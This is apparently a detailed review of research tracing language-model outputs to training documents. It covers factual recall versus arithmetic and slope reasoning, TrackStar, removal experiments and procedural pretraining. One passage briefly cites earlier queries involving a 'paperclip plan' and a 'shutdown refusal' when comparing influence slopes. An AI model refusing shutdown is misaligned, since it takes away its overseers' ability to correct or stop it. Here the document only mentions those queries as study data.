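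A comparison between the models raises another doubt. Across the 36 prompts given to both, the correlation between a prompt's 7B and 35B scores averages 0.02. The highest is only 0.19, for a prompt about the capital of Belgium that both models answered identically. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the larger model relies on very different pretraining data. That may be right, but both models learned from the same corpus, and six of the documents that explain slopes rank in the top 100 for both. Perhaps most of the 5 million scores depend more on peculiarities of each model's parameters than on what the documents contain. If so, those peculiarities would also explain some of the correlation within each model.

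### Lower influence per nat

Ruis and colleagues next added up the positive scores from the top of each ranking down and expressed the totals per nat. At any depth in the ranking, the total is usually lower for a reasoning query than for a factual one, and the difference is larger for the 35B model. The totals also vary less among reasoning queries. Ruis and colleagues infer that a model depends less on each document when it reasons. They argue that for facts, whether the sample includes a highly influential document depends more on chance.

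The choice of queries is a simpler explanation for the difference in variability. The 40 factual queries cover largely unrelated subjects, while the 40 reasoning queries are 20 versions of each of two problems. Near-copies of a problem should have similar totals however the model solves them.

The control queries also make the difference in level harder to interpret. Both control sets have higher and more variable influence per nat than the reasoning queries. The mountain on Zog is invented, so the model has to copy its name and height from the prompt. If a query like this can have high influence per nat, a high value does not by itself show that a model is recalling something from its training data.

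Dividing by nats may partly explain the difference. An answer that the model can copy from the prompt is very predictable and may contain few nats, and dividing by a small number magnifies any influence. The same could happen with short factual answers. The result still supports the narrow claim that the sampled documents account for less of each nat in the worked solutions, but it doesn't show that the difference comes from reasoning as opposed to recall.

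Scores per nat are generally higher in the larger model. For the factual prompts that the models share, 81% of the top 50,000 scores are higher for the 35B model, and on average they are 1.9 times as large. For the slope prompts, the figures are 54% and 1.3. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model learns more from the same documents, especially about facts. In the 2023 study, the top scores instead fell as models grew. Those scores weren't corrected for information content and came from different models, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

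### Searching for the answers

Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for each query, the top 0.01% of the sample, to see whether the influential documents contained the answers. They first divided each score by the size of the document's gradient, which reduces the number of irrelevant documents at the top. They then checked keyword matches in the top 100 by hand. They also had Command R+, a larger Cohere model, look for answers in all 500, and checked its findings themselves.

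A factual answer counted as found if a single document stated it. For a reasoning answer, the search had to find every step, though the steps could come from different documents.

| | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Times a factual answer appeared, over all queries | 30 | 15 |
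| Times a full reasoning answer appeared, over all queries | 2 | 0 |

Ruis and colleagues explain in the web post that the percentages refer only to queries the model answered correctly. For facts, they represent 11 of 20 queries for the smaller model and 6 of 20 for the larger. Among the questions that each model got wrong, the correct answer turned up for only one. The larger model's lower percentage doesn't show that it relies less on such documents, since its questions were more obscure.

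As expected, some of the documents ranked highly for factual questions contain the answer. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7 all do, and the first is a list of trivia questions that includes almost the same one. The answer also appears in a Portuguese news report about a young climber on Everest. For the 35B model, a pest-control company's page about flies, which mentions that the larvae are called maggots, ranks sixth for a question on that subject and is not in the top 10 for any other query.

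The low figures for reasoning are informative only if the sample contained the answers, and for arithmetic it often did. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the wider sample and, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, found documents outside the top 500 that contained answers to individual steps. For example, a post about a number puzzle includes 5 + 4 = 9 but ranks only 2,140th for (5 + 4) * 2.

One of the two successful searches is also doubtful evidence of recall. For (5 − 3) * 12, the second-ranked document works through exercises on the order of operations, one of which uses 5 − 3 = 2. The same document is in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, so its influence probably comes more from the exercises in general than from that subtraction.

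For slopes and linear equations, the wider search found answers to only three steps outside the top 500. The 35B model had no arithmetic queries, so its 0% is little evidence of whether it would use such answers if they were available. The best evidence against recall comes from the 7B model's results on 20 small arithmetic problems.

Across all their searches for that model, Ruis and colleagues found 73 documents with answers to factual queries, 35 of them in the top 0.02%, and 43 with answers to reasoning steps, 9 of them in the top 0.02%. Both proportions are probably too high, because the researchers searched the top more thoroughly than the rest. But the difference between them is consistent with the main result, in that an answer to a reasoning step is less likely to rank highly than a statement of a fact.

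### A slope problem and a JavaScript function

If the answers rarely explain why documents are influential, something else in the documents must. One query asks for the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47). The 7B model labels the points A and B and subtracts the x-coordinates (74 − 93 = −19) and the y-coordinates (47 − 28 = 19). It divides 19 by −19 and writes the ratio as 1/−1. It then unnecessarily multiplies by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", but makes a mistake in doing so and ends up with the correct answer, −1.

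Among the documents that rank highly for slope queries, Ruis and colleagues show a short function in JavaScript, a programming language used on websites. It takes the coordinates of two points and checks whether the x-coordinates are equal, in which case the line is vertical. Otherwise it calculates

m = (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1)

and b = y1 − m * x1, and returns the equation y = mx + b. For the points in the query, it would calculate m = 19/(−19) = −1 and b = 28 + 93 = 121. The document mentions none of these numbers, so the model could not have copied the answer from it. It could have learned which quantities to subtract and what to divide by what.

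The function and the model's answer also both call the coordinates x1, x2, y1 and y2, and the score covers every word and symbol of the answer. Some of the function's influence may therefore come from making the text "x2 − x1" more likely, rather than from teaching the model how to find a slope.

Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appear in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries on the 7B model and for all 20 on the 35B model. Ruis and colleagues found 20 different such documents, 7 with code and 13 with equations. These appeared 38 times in the 7B rankings and 51 times in the 35B rankings, an average of about two or three per query, so most of the top 100 documents for a slope query must be of other kinds.

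To classify more documents, Ruis and colleagues used Command R+ to label the top 500 for each reasoning query. For the 7B slope queries, it labelled 73% of the query-document pairs as containing similar arithmetic on similar numbers, and 16% as containing code that calculates the slope between two points. The second figure is far higher than the manual count would suggest, so either the manual search missed many documents or Command R+ applied the label too freely. It did overuse another label, "reasoning traces", which the researchers discarded for that reason.

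For linear equations, Command R+ most often assigned the label for equations that the document does not solve. It used this label over 13,000 times, compared with about 2,400 for mathematics that solves an equation for a variable. A document with unsolved equations has the right subject and notation but doesn't show how to solve them. This fits with the weak correlations for the same task.

The influential documents also come from different sources for factual and reasoning queries. Among the 50 most influential documents for reasoning queries, text from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a large programming section, is 50 times as common as in the training data with the 7B model and 62 times with the 35B model. Code from other sources is about twice as common as expected between ranks 5,000 and 50,000. In the top 50 for factual queries, a collection of mathematics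 and trivia is over-represented 27 times with the 7B model and 16 times with the 35B model, and Wikipedia 5 and 6 times respectively.

Ruis and colleagues take this as evidence that code is important for mathematical reasoning. But StackExchange and code are also over-represented for the reasoning control queries, which involve no reasoning, and among the documents with the most negative scores, which make the answers less likely. The multipliers show that the models' worked solutions are sensitive to code, but they don't show that more code would improve those solutions. ArXiv papers are a better candidate for a source that specifically supports reasoning, because they are less over-represented for the control queries.

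### Steeper rankings for reasoning

These results don't establish whether influence is more concentrated for facts or for reasoning. To measure this, Ruis and colleagues fitted a straight line to the rank plot of each query's top 500 documents, where a steeper line means more concentrated influence. The table gives the average slopes and the score they imply at rank 100, as a percentage of the score at rank 1.

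| Queries | Slope, reasoning | Slope, facts | Score at rank 100, reasoning | Score at rank 100, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, answered correctly | −0.36 | −0.34 | 19% | 21% |
| 7B, answered incorrectly | −0.33 | −0.34 | 22% | 21% |
| 35B, answered correctly | −0.36 | −0.32 | 19% | 23% |
| 35B, answered incorrectly | −0.38 | −0.34 | 17% | 21% |

On the 35B model, influence is more concentrated for reasoning queries than for factual ones, whether or not the model answers correctly. The 7B model shows a slight difference in the same direction for correct answers, but it disappears when all queries are included. A second measure, the share of total positive influence held by the top-ranked documents, is also higher for reasoning queries on the 35B model.

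This result is the opposite of what a reader of the common summary would expect. The summary usually omits it, as does the study's abstract, including the version that Ruis and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. In the statement that reasoning "draws thinly on many documents", "thinly" fairly describes the influence per nat, but these rankings don't support "many" if it means that influence is spread over more documents than it is for facts.

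The difference is small, though. In an ideal power-law tail, slopes of −0.36 and −0.32 would give the top 1% of documents 5.2% and 4.4% of the total. Both kinds of query have fairly flat rankings compared with the most concentrated queries from 2023. Their average slopes correspond to α values between about 3.6 and 4.1, whereas the paperclip plan and the shutdown refusal had values of 2.1 and 2.28. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the models, corpora and fitting methods all differ. Ruis and colleagues fitted their lines by least squares, the method that Clauset and colleagues warn against, but any resulting error should affect facts and reasoning similarly.

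For correct answers on the 35B model, the difference between reasoning and facts is significant at the 5% level, but the test assumes that each query is an independent observation. The 20 slope queries share many of their influential documents, and the scores for some pairs are almost identical. A single unusual document could therefore steepen the line for many queries. This makes the effective number of observations smaller than the number of queries, so the true p-value is probably higher.

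Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, so influence is divided among the many documents that state it, while a procedure might need fewer strong examples. They point out that factual answers often appear several times in the top 500, and that the web pages and news articles that make up most of the corpus probably contain more material relevant to facts than to mathematics.

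The idea is plausible because repetition does lower and even out individual scores, but there is little evidence for it. The answers the search found appear in only two or three of the top 500 documents on average, too few to flatten a ranking. The explanation also implies that rankings should be steeper for obscure facts, which fewer documents state, than for familiar ones. But the 35B model's factual rankings are no steeper than the 7B model's, even though its questions were more obscure. A fairer test would compare common and rare facts on the same model.

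Ruis and colleagues also warn that the result may be due to noise. The steepest slope, −0.45, is for a query about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). The most influential document for that query is a web page about a lunar eclipse in December 1946, as seen from an island in Kiribati. No other query had an obviously unrelated document in first place, but seemingly irrelevant documents generally appeared more often in the 35B rankings than in the 7B rankings, where the researchers noticed none.

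Noise could still explain the difference between facts and slopes, although in their view it can't easily do so because it should affect all queries equally. Reasoning queries have lower scores per nat, so a spurious score of a given size would stand out more among them and make the line steeper. The concentration result is also clearest on the model with the most irrelevant documents and almost absent on the other, as one would expect if noise were the cause. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, considered the scores of single documents too noisy to identify which parts of a corpus support which abilities, so they combined them into 576 categories of text.

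Reasoning and facts seem to be about equally concentrated on the 7B model, with reasoning perhaps slightly more concentrated on the 35B model. This is not enough to conclude that reasoning depends on fewer documents than facts do.

### Documents that the sample may have missed

A more radical interpretation is that the models may have learned to solve these problems from a few rare documents, none of which were among the 5 million sampled. The reasoning scores would then be low because the sample contained only weak background influences, and they would vary little because every query lacked its main sources. Ruis and colleagues raise this possibility and note that it would reverse their conclusion, since reasoning would then rely on sparse and infrequent data. Influence on reasoning would also be more concentrated than they measured.

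They consider this unlikely, partly because the top documents are clearly relevant, and because the sample contains many answers to reasoning steps, and these answers have little influence. The second reason is a good argument against the idea that the rare documents are pages that state the answers. If stating 5 + 4 = 9 doesn't make a document in the sample influential, there is little reason to think it would do so outside the sample. But this applies mainly to arithmetic, because the sample contained few answers for the other two tasks. There could still be rare documents of a different kind, such as an unusually clear set of worked solutions.

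The relevance of the top documents is weaker evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues object that the study did not explicitly verify that the highest-scoring documents have the property that matters for the model's behaviour. A document may score highly because it shares some other feature with the query, such as notation or layout. Even if all the top documents were relevant, more influential ones could exist elsewhere in the corpus.

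Ruis and colleagues also cite the correlations between queries of the same task. These show that the documents in the sample affect similar problems in similar ways, which would be surprising if each problem depended entirely on its own sources. But the correlations cover only the scored documents. A model could draw on a shared background of mathematical text, which would produce the correlations, and still get most of its ability from documents outside the sample. The argument hardly applies to linear equations, where superficial similarities explain most of the correlation.

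Their remaining argument is that the control queries look similar but do not show the same pattern. This counts against the idea that any text about slopes or sums would have low and steady influence per nat. It is weak evidence about missing documents, because a model can answer a control query by copying from the prompt. The model would not need rare sources for that query under either interpretation, so both predict a different pattern.

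Ruis and colleagues also briefly make a point that is more persuasive than any of these. A model seems unlikely to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers from rare documents when examples of such calculations are everywhere. This argument rests on plausibility rather than on the scores, but it is strong for arithmetic and reasonable for slopes, which many textbooks and programming sites explain.

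The study gives good reason to doubt that each of the 60 reasoning problems depends on 100 decisive documents of its own, but it can't rule out ten. As a rough calculation, suppose that the whole corpus is a thousand times as large as the sample. With 100 decisive documents per problem, or 6,000 in all, the sample should contain about six, and the chance of its containing none is only 0.25%. With ten per problem, the expected number falls to 0.6 and the chance of finding none rises to 55%.

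Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by choosing the documents more deliberately. Sindlinger and colleagues also started with a sample of 5 million texts, which were single sentences, but they added the sentences they had identified as supporting each fact. The same approach would work for slopes if someone first collected the pages that explain them. Another option is to search the full corpus instead of a sample. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes a method that needs less computation and searches a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for documents that influence an 8-billion-parameter model. That is over 60 times as much text as Ruis and colleagues could cover.

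## Do factual answers come from documents that state the fact? Tests to 2026

Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 documents for only 55% of the factual questions that one of their models got right, and 30% for the other. The models may have learned the other facts from different kinds of text, or the scores may have underrated the documents that state those facts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need facts whose sources they already know.

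In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and kept only the facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, they mixed the sentences that state it with up to 300 others and compared several ways of ranking the mixture. The best was BM25, a standard keyword search that counts shared words, gives rare words more weight and doesn't use the language model. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.78, where 1 means that a fact-stating sentence always comes first and 0.5 means, for example, that the first such sentence always comes second. The best ranking by gradients alone reached 0.62.

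The order reversed when Akyürek and colleagues used invented facts about numbered entities. Each entity had four interchangeable names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", so matching words was less useful. The gradient method scored 1.00 and keyword search 0.88. With real facts, keyword search benefits because sentences often share their wording with the question. mT5's pretraining data also included Wikipedia, so the model may have partly learned many of the real facts, in which case fine-tuning on them would have produced only weak gradients. *FASTTRACK* (2024) confirms that keyword search depends heavily on wording, since the method's precision and recall both fell by a wide margin after paraphrasing.

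### Searching a model's entire pretraining corpus

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Tyler Chang, Dheeraj Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, extended the test from facts learned in fine-tuning to facts learned in pretraining. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the 365 million passages in the English part of C4, and ranked every passage for each of 5,415 facts. A typical prompt is "Carleton College is located in the following country:", completed by "USA".

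Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers, which the researchers can store and reuse for any query. The stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also gives less weight to what the gradients of similar prompts have in common, such as the effect of the phrase "is located in the following country", and rescales every gradient to the same length. Without these two steps, long and irrelevant passages dominated the rankings, and a passage stating the fact reached the top ten for only 1.5% of the facts. Rescaling alone raised this to 39.3%, and both steps together raised it to 51.5%. A low success rate in fact tracing can therefore result from the method, though Ruis and colleagues also corrected for gradient size before their search.

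TrackStar's 51.5% is impressive, because ten passages out of 365 million is a much stricter cut-off than 500 documents out of 5 million. But keyword search put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, so for at least 33% of the facts, C4 contains such a passage and TrackStar ranked it below tenth. These figures are approximate, because a language model judged whether each passage states the fact, and a manual check found errors in 11% to 13% of its judgements.

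A high success rate would not prove that influence is concentrated, either. Because every gradient is scaled to the same length, the scores measure similarity of direction. They can rank passages but can't measure the top ten's share of the total influence. Chang and colleagues also traced the correct answer for every question, including the 1,592 that the model got wrong. In a parallel test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar found a sentence stating the fact for 49% of the facts the model got right and 52% of those it got wrong. Finding such a sentence near the top is therefore not evidence that the model learned the fact from it.

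### One more training step

Chang and colleagues used a test they call tail-patching to check whether the retrieved passages affect the model. They trained the finished model for a single step on one retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They did this separately for each of the top ten passages and averaged the results.

| Passages | Facts with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points |
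|---|---|---|
| C4, keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| C4, TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| Wikipedia, keyword search | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia, TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 |
| Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact | All | 0.52 |

On C4, TrackStar's passages raise the answer's probability two and a half times as much as those from keyword search. The Wikipedia test used 19.6 million sentences from article abstracts, annotated to show which ones state each fact (2.5 per fact on average). Surprisingly, training on the sentences that state the fact helps less than training on the ones TrackStar selects. The gap is wider when only the first sentence on each list is counted, with 0.89 points for the annotated sentences and 1.90 for TrackStar's.

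Ranking passages from C4 by the product of the two gradients, without TrackStar's last two corrections, selected ones that raised the probability of the answer by only 0.04 points. Using gradients therefore does not by itself explain TrackStar's advantage, although the test might favour such rankings because a small training step changes the log-probability of the answer roughly in proportion to that product.

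A more serious limitation is that tail-patching measures how one more passage would affect a model that has finished training, which can differ greatly from what taught the model the fact. If the model has already read the fact many times, another statement of it adds little, as in the toy example of the invented capital. The results are consistent with this. For facts the model already gets right, a Wikipedia sentence stating the fact adds 0.32 points and a sentence from TrackStar adds 0.69. For facts it gets wrong, they add 1.10 and 1.42. The fact-stating sentence is thus less than half as effective as TrackStar's choice when the model knows the answer, and about three quarters as effective when it doesn't. This saturation probably explains part of the gap, but fact-stating sentences add less even for unknown facts.

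### Names, common answers and patterns

The other influential passages mostly make the correct answer easier to guess. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage is about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia, and the second is a comment on a song with both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu" in its title. Neither mentions Shumye, but someone who had read only these two passages could guess that a person called Alemayehu died in Addis Ababa.

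Some passages supply the type of answer or the form of the relation. The top passage for "Disneyland is named after" describes how Gerlaw City got its name from Robert Gerlaw. Other passages contain a fact that makes the answer very likely. The model answers that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, and the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some results are plain failures, such as a podcast about comics that ranks first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

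Across all the facts, 62% of TrackStar's top-ten passages contain at least part of the answer's name. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages make the model more likely to give that answer, whatever the question. For example, a model trained on many passages containing "New York" would be more likely to answer "New York" when asked for any city.

The mix of top-ten passages depends on how common the fact is, which Chang and colleagues measure by counting the C4 passages that mention both of its entities. For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, close to 40% of the top ten state the fact, and another 40% match at least part of one entity's name. For rarer facts, partial matches such as a shared first name are more frequent. For facts with more than 10,000 such passages, fewer of the top ten state the fact or even mention its entities. Some of these very common "facts" are dataset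 errors, like the prompt "City is located in the following country:". Chang and colleagues also suspect saturation, because the model learns common facts early in training.

Wrong answers fit the same explanation. TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer for 28.5% of the answers marked wrong, but many of these were correct. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, while the model calls him an actor, and he is both. Most of the passages TrackStar found for wrong answers match only part of the question or answer, as expected if the model was guessing from names and common associations.

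Chang and colleagues also compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same facts. Fact-stating sentences ranked higher for the larger models, and they rose in the rankings as training went on. The comparison is better evidence about size than the 2024 study, which mostly gave its two models different questions. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. But the gradients of a better model may simply be less noisy, which would improve the rankings without any change in how the model learned.

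### Removing the documents

Researchers can test these explanations by removing the text and retraining the model. Most such studies use co-occurrence, where both entities in a fact appear in the same passage, as a stand-in for text that states the fact. This is imperfect because a page can mention Paris and France without stating that Paris is the capital of France.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reran short stretches of the early training of OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers publish the training data in the order it was used. They identified facts that the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models first got right at the end of a stretch and still got right much later. They then repeated the training on that stretch with unrelated documents in place of those that mention both entities in the fact.

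Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer for that type of relation. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentions either entity, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, even though the larger intervention replaced 17% to 44% of the documents, so the replacements mainly affected the targeted facts. Adding co-occurrences by moving documents forward from the next stretch taught the models many facts earlier.

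The models may have already half learned some facts from earlier documents and needed only a little more exposure to one of the entities. Each model had trained for at least 1,500 steps on unaltered text before the replayed stretches, which lasted only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. Nadkarni and colleagues list this partial learning among the possible explanations, along with chains of facts across several documents. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that models learn facts largely from documents that mention only one of the entities.

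They also tested exam questions, which often have no obvious pair of entities, by replacing the 1,000 documents that keyword search ranked highest for each question. On one set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48%, against a baseline of 25%. Documents found by keyword search can therefore matter a great deal during training, even if they add little to a finished model in the tail-patch test.

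Sindlinger and colleagues removed text from all of training rather than a short stretch. They trained GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia and on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and tested only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences. A fact counted as learned if the model ranked the right answer above every alternative in three different phrasings. For each learned fact, they removed every sentence they could find that names both entities. They also removed sentences that name only one of them, unless that entity was mentioned at least 30,000 times.

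After retraining on the filtered text, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia and from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus. The original Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts, and the retrained model lost 261 of them, or roughly 40%. But it also gained around 160 facts that the original got wrong, so the net loss was only about 100. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For instance, with "Warsaw" gone from much of the text, the model could correctly answer "Prague" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic.

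Some of the gains and losses are probably due to chance, because the two models saw their data in different orders and the researchers trained only one of each. So 40% probably overstates how many facts depended on the removed sentences, while 3 points out of 20 understates it. By either figure, most of the learned facts survived the removal.

Grammar gave a clearer result. Words like "anymore" and "ever" normally need a negative or a question, so most speakers accept "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". A model trained on the full Common Corpus sample chose the correct sentence in 86% of such pairs. A model trained without the sentences that show this pattern did so in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on two of the other three grammatical patterns also fell to chance or below in the larger models. A grammatical pattern of this kind depends on a small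 set of words, so a filter can catch most of the relevant sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues find that the evidence for a fact is much harder to isolate.

Their influence rankings show a similar contrast. For the facts that the Wikipedia model lost after filtering, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mention both entities in the fact, while 66% mention just one. When they ranked sentences by how much more each supports the correct answer than a wrong one, at most 26% of the top ten for the Wikipedia facts mentioned both entities. For the best-recovered grammatical pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained that pattern.

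The 19% is striking because filtering had made the model lose these facts. Sentences with one entity are far more common, which partly explains the result. The scoring method also favours very short texts because it gives every gradient the same length, so a fragment like "Buenos Aires, October 23." can rank highly because of a single name. Fragments without a full verb make up 22% of the top-ranked sentences. The 66% therefore probably overstates how much the model learns from isolated names.

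### What removal leaves behind

A filter that looks for both names in one sentence misses facts spread over two sentences. "Einstein moved to America in 1933. He died in Princeton" states where Einstein died, but neither sentence contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton". *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such text matters. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and trained it further on Persian, removing different amounts of evidence about 500 facts. They then tested it in Persian, with four plausible wrong answers per question.

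| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that name neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| No Persian training | All | 26.0% |

Removing the 0.6% of text with both names lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Removing the other sentences about the subject lowered it by a further 7.6, and the random removal shows that having less text didn't cause this further drop. The model might have carried some of the surviving facts over from English, but among facts it got wrong in English, accuracy in Persian was still 30.1% after the first removal and 24.4% after the second. Oji and colleagues conclude that the Persian text still contained evidence for these facts, probably spread across neighbouring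 sentences.

Another test replaced the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that kept the name but gave no useful information. Accuracy was 28.0%, lower than with no mentions of the subject. Familiarity with a name alone therefore doesn't seem to help, although the repetitiveness of the replacement sentences may itself have lowered accuracy. Sentences that name only the subject presumably help through the rest of their content.

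Accuracy also depended on the choice of wrong answers. In the model that had seen no Persian sentence about the subjects, it rose from 32.4% to 42.4% when the wrong answers were drawn at random from the same relation. The model could often rule out a random city for a person with a Persian name, but had more trouble choosing among Iranian cities. TrackStar's passages about shared names would support this kind of guess, which can look like knowledge of the fact on an easy test.

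Searching for an entity's name also misses passages that refer to it in other ways. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated English Wikipedia so that a researcher can find every passage about an entity, including those that call the Buffalo Bills football team "Buffalo" or "the team". For 66% to 80% of the 1,000 entities they tested, this approach found more relevant passages than searching for names. Adding alternative names to the search brought in irrelevant passages, because a name such as "Buffalo" also matches the city and the animal. In the worst case, only 27% of the passages retrieved were about the right entity.

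Every removal study based on names therefore leaves in some text that supports the fact and deletes some unrelated text. If a model still answers correctly after filtering, that is weak evidence that it learned the fact without training on text that states it. Losing the fact is more informative, provided that a control for the amount of text removed, like the one in the Persian study, shows no similar loss.

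### Rare facts and familiar ones

The number of documents an answer can be traced to depends largely on how often the fact recurs. A handful of copies doesn't prevent tracing, because a person can immediately recognise the sources that share the influence. In the example that Meeus and colleagues show from their near-duplicate experiment, the five most influential records are the original and its four near-duplicates. They saw the same pattern with photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, where one picture had an influence of 0.6680 on itself and an almost identical picture had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

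Facts with hundreds of sources are an intermediate case. TrackStar can find several passages that state such a fact, and these are reasonable examples of where the model might have learned it. But there is little reason to think the model depended on those passages in particular when hundreds of others mention the same two entities. For facts with tens of thousands of sources, even good examples are harder to find, as with the first American president in the 2023 study.

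Models often don't learn facts that only a few documents state, though these should be the easiest to trace. Gottesman and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on their annotated Wikipedia. How often a question's subject and answer appear together predicted correct answers better than how often either is mentioned or how popular its page is. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the two often appear together, but only 7.4% of all questions, most of which concern obscure facts. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer share at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer facts.

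Between one checkpoint and the next, however, the study's largest model learned about 8% of the facts whose entities appeared together in only one to ten passages during that interval. Answers that use such facts, or new facts from fine-tuning, are the most likely to depend on a few documents. But a model may answer correctly about an obscure person by guessing from the name, as with Alemayehu Shumye, and the documents behind that guess need not state the fact.

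The common summary is therefore right that documents stating a fact help a model recall it, but usually wrong that there are only a few of them. The facts a model recalls most reliably tend to be those that appeared many times in its training data, so its recall of them is unlikely to depend on any small set of documents.

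## Does reasoning come from shared procedures? Tests of 2025 and 2026

The other half of the common summary is that reasoning draws on many documents that show a procedure. In 2024, the evidence for this was mainly correlated influence scores for slope problems, and shared wording could explain part of that correlation. A stronger test is to change a model's training data and measure whether the model gets better or worse at problems whose answers are not in that data.

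### Training on procedures without facts

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained very small transformers on sequences that contain no facts. Some sequences were correctly nested brackets, such as ([{}]). In others, every bracket closed, but not necessarily in nested order. Other models learned to copy a string of symbols or to remove repeated symbols from it. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a different task and compared it with a model that started from random parameters.

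In the retrieval task, the model reads 30 marker-value pairs, then one of the markers, and must return that marker's value. The addition task uses five-digit numbers, and the sorting task uses lists of ten. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training before the task | Retrieval | Addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 11.3 | 59.1 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets, 16 kinds | 96.9 | 87.8 | 95.5 |
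| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Unnested brackets, 16 kinds | 18.6 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| Copying | 18.8 | 54.7 | 19.9 |
| Deleting repeats | 18.9 | 53.4 | 93.5 |

The jump in retrieval from 11.3% to over 96% is good causal evidence that a procedure can transfer, since bracket sequences contain none of the markers or values. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to look back for the one that is still open, and retrieval also requires looking back. But unnested brackets barely help, and Shinnick and colleagues say they have no basic explanation for the difference. Training on copying cuts sorting accuracy from 82.7% to 19.9%, and reducing the kinds of nested bracket from 16 to 4 turns a gain in addition into a loss. For multiplication, the best result was 46.7%, against 42.7% from random parameters, and that difference is within the variation between runs.

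The benefit often lay in the attention layers, which let a transformer use information from earlier in the text. When the researchers transferred only these layers from the copying model and started the rest from random values, retrieval accuracy rose from 18.8% to 99.0%. Randomly shuffling the transferred parameters within each layer removed much of the benefit for retrieval and addition, so that benefit depended on how the parameters were arranged and not only on their sizes. The 2023 and 2024 attribution studies left the attention layers out of their scores. If large models also keep procedures there, those studies missed part of the training documents' influence.

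The experiment differs greatly from a language model solving a slope problem. Most of these models had two layers, and they were trained on about ten million examples of each of the three tasks in the table before the test. Procedural training gave them a better starting point for learning a task, but they still needed training on the task itself.

### Hard mathematics and easy code

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studied harder problems and larger models, but only in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 17,000 long worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had written the solutions. The researchers then used EK-FAC to estimate how much each example raised the average log-probability of a sample of correct answers.

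The most influential examples for mathematics and for programming came mostly from the same subject, but many examples from the other subject also scored highly. Hard problems in both subjects had the most influence on mathematics, while easy programming problems had the most influence on programming. In a separate experiment with short solutions, mathematical problems that introduce an unknown x helped programming more than other mathematical problems did. Kou and colleagues attribute this partly to precise symbolic language, so the influence may come from notation as well as methods of reasoning.

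To test the scores, they replaced easy mathematics problems with harder ones and hard programming problems with easier ones, keeping the total at 17,000, and trained the model again. They also tried the opposite mixture. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
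| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |

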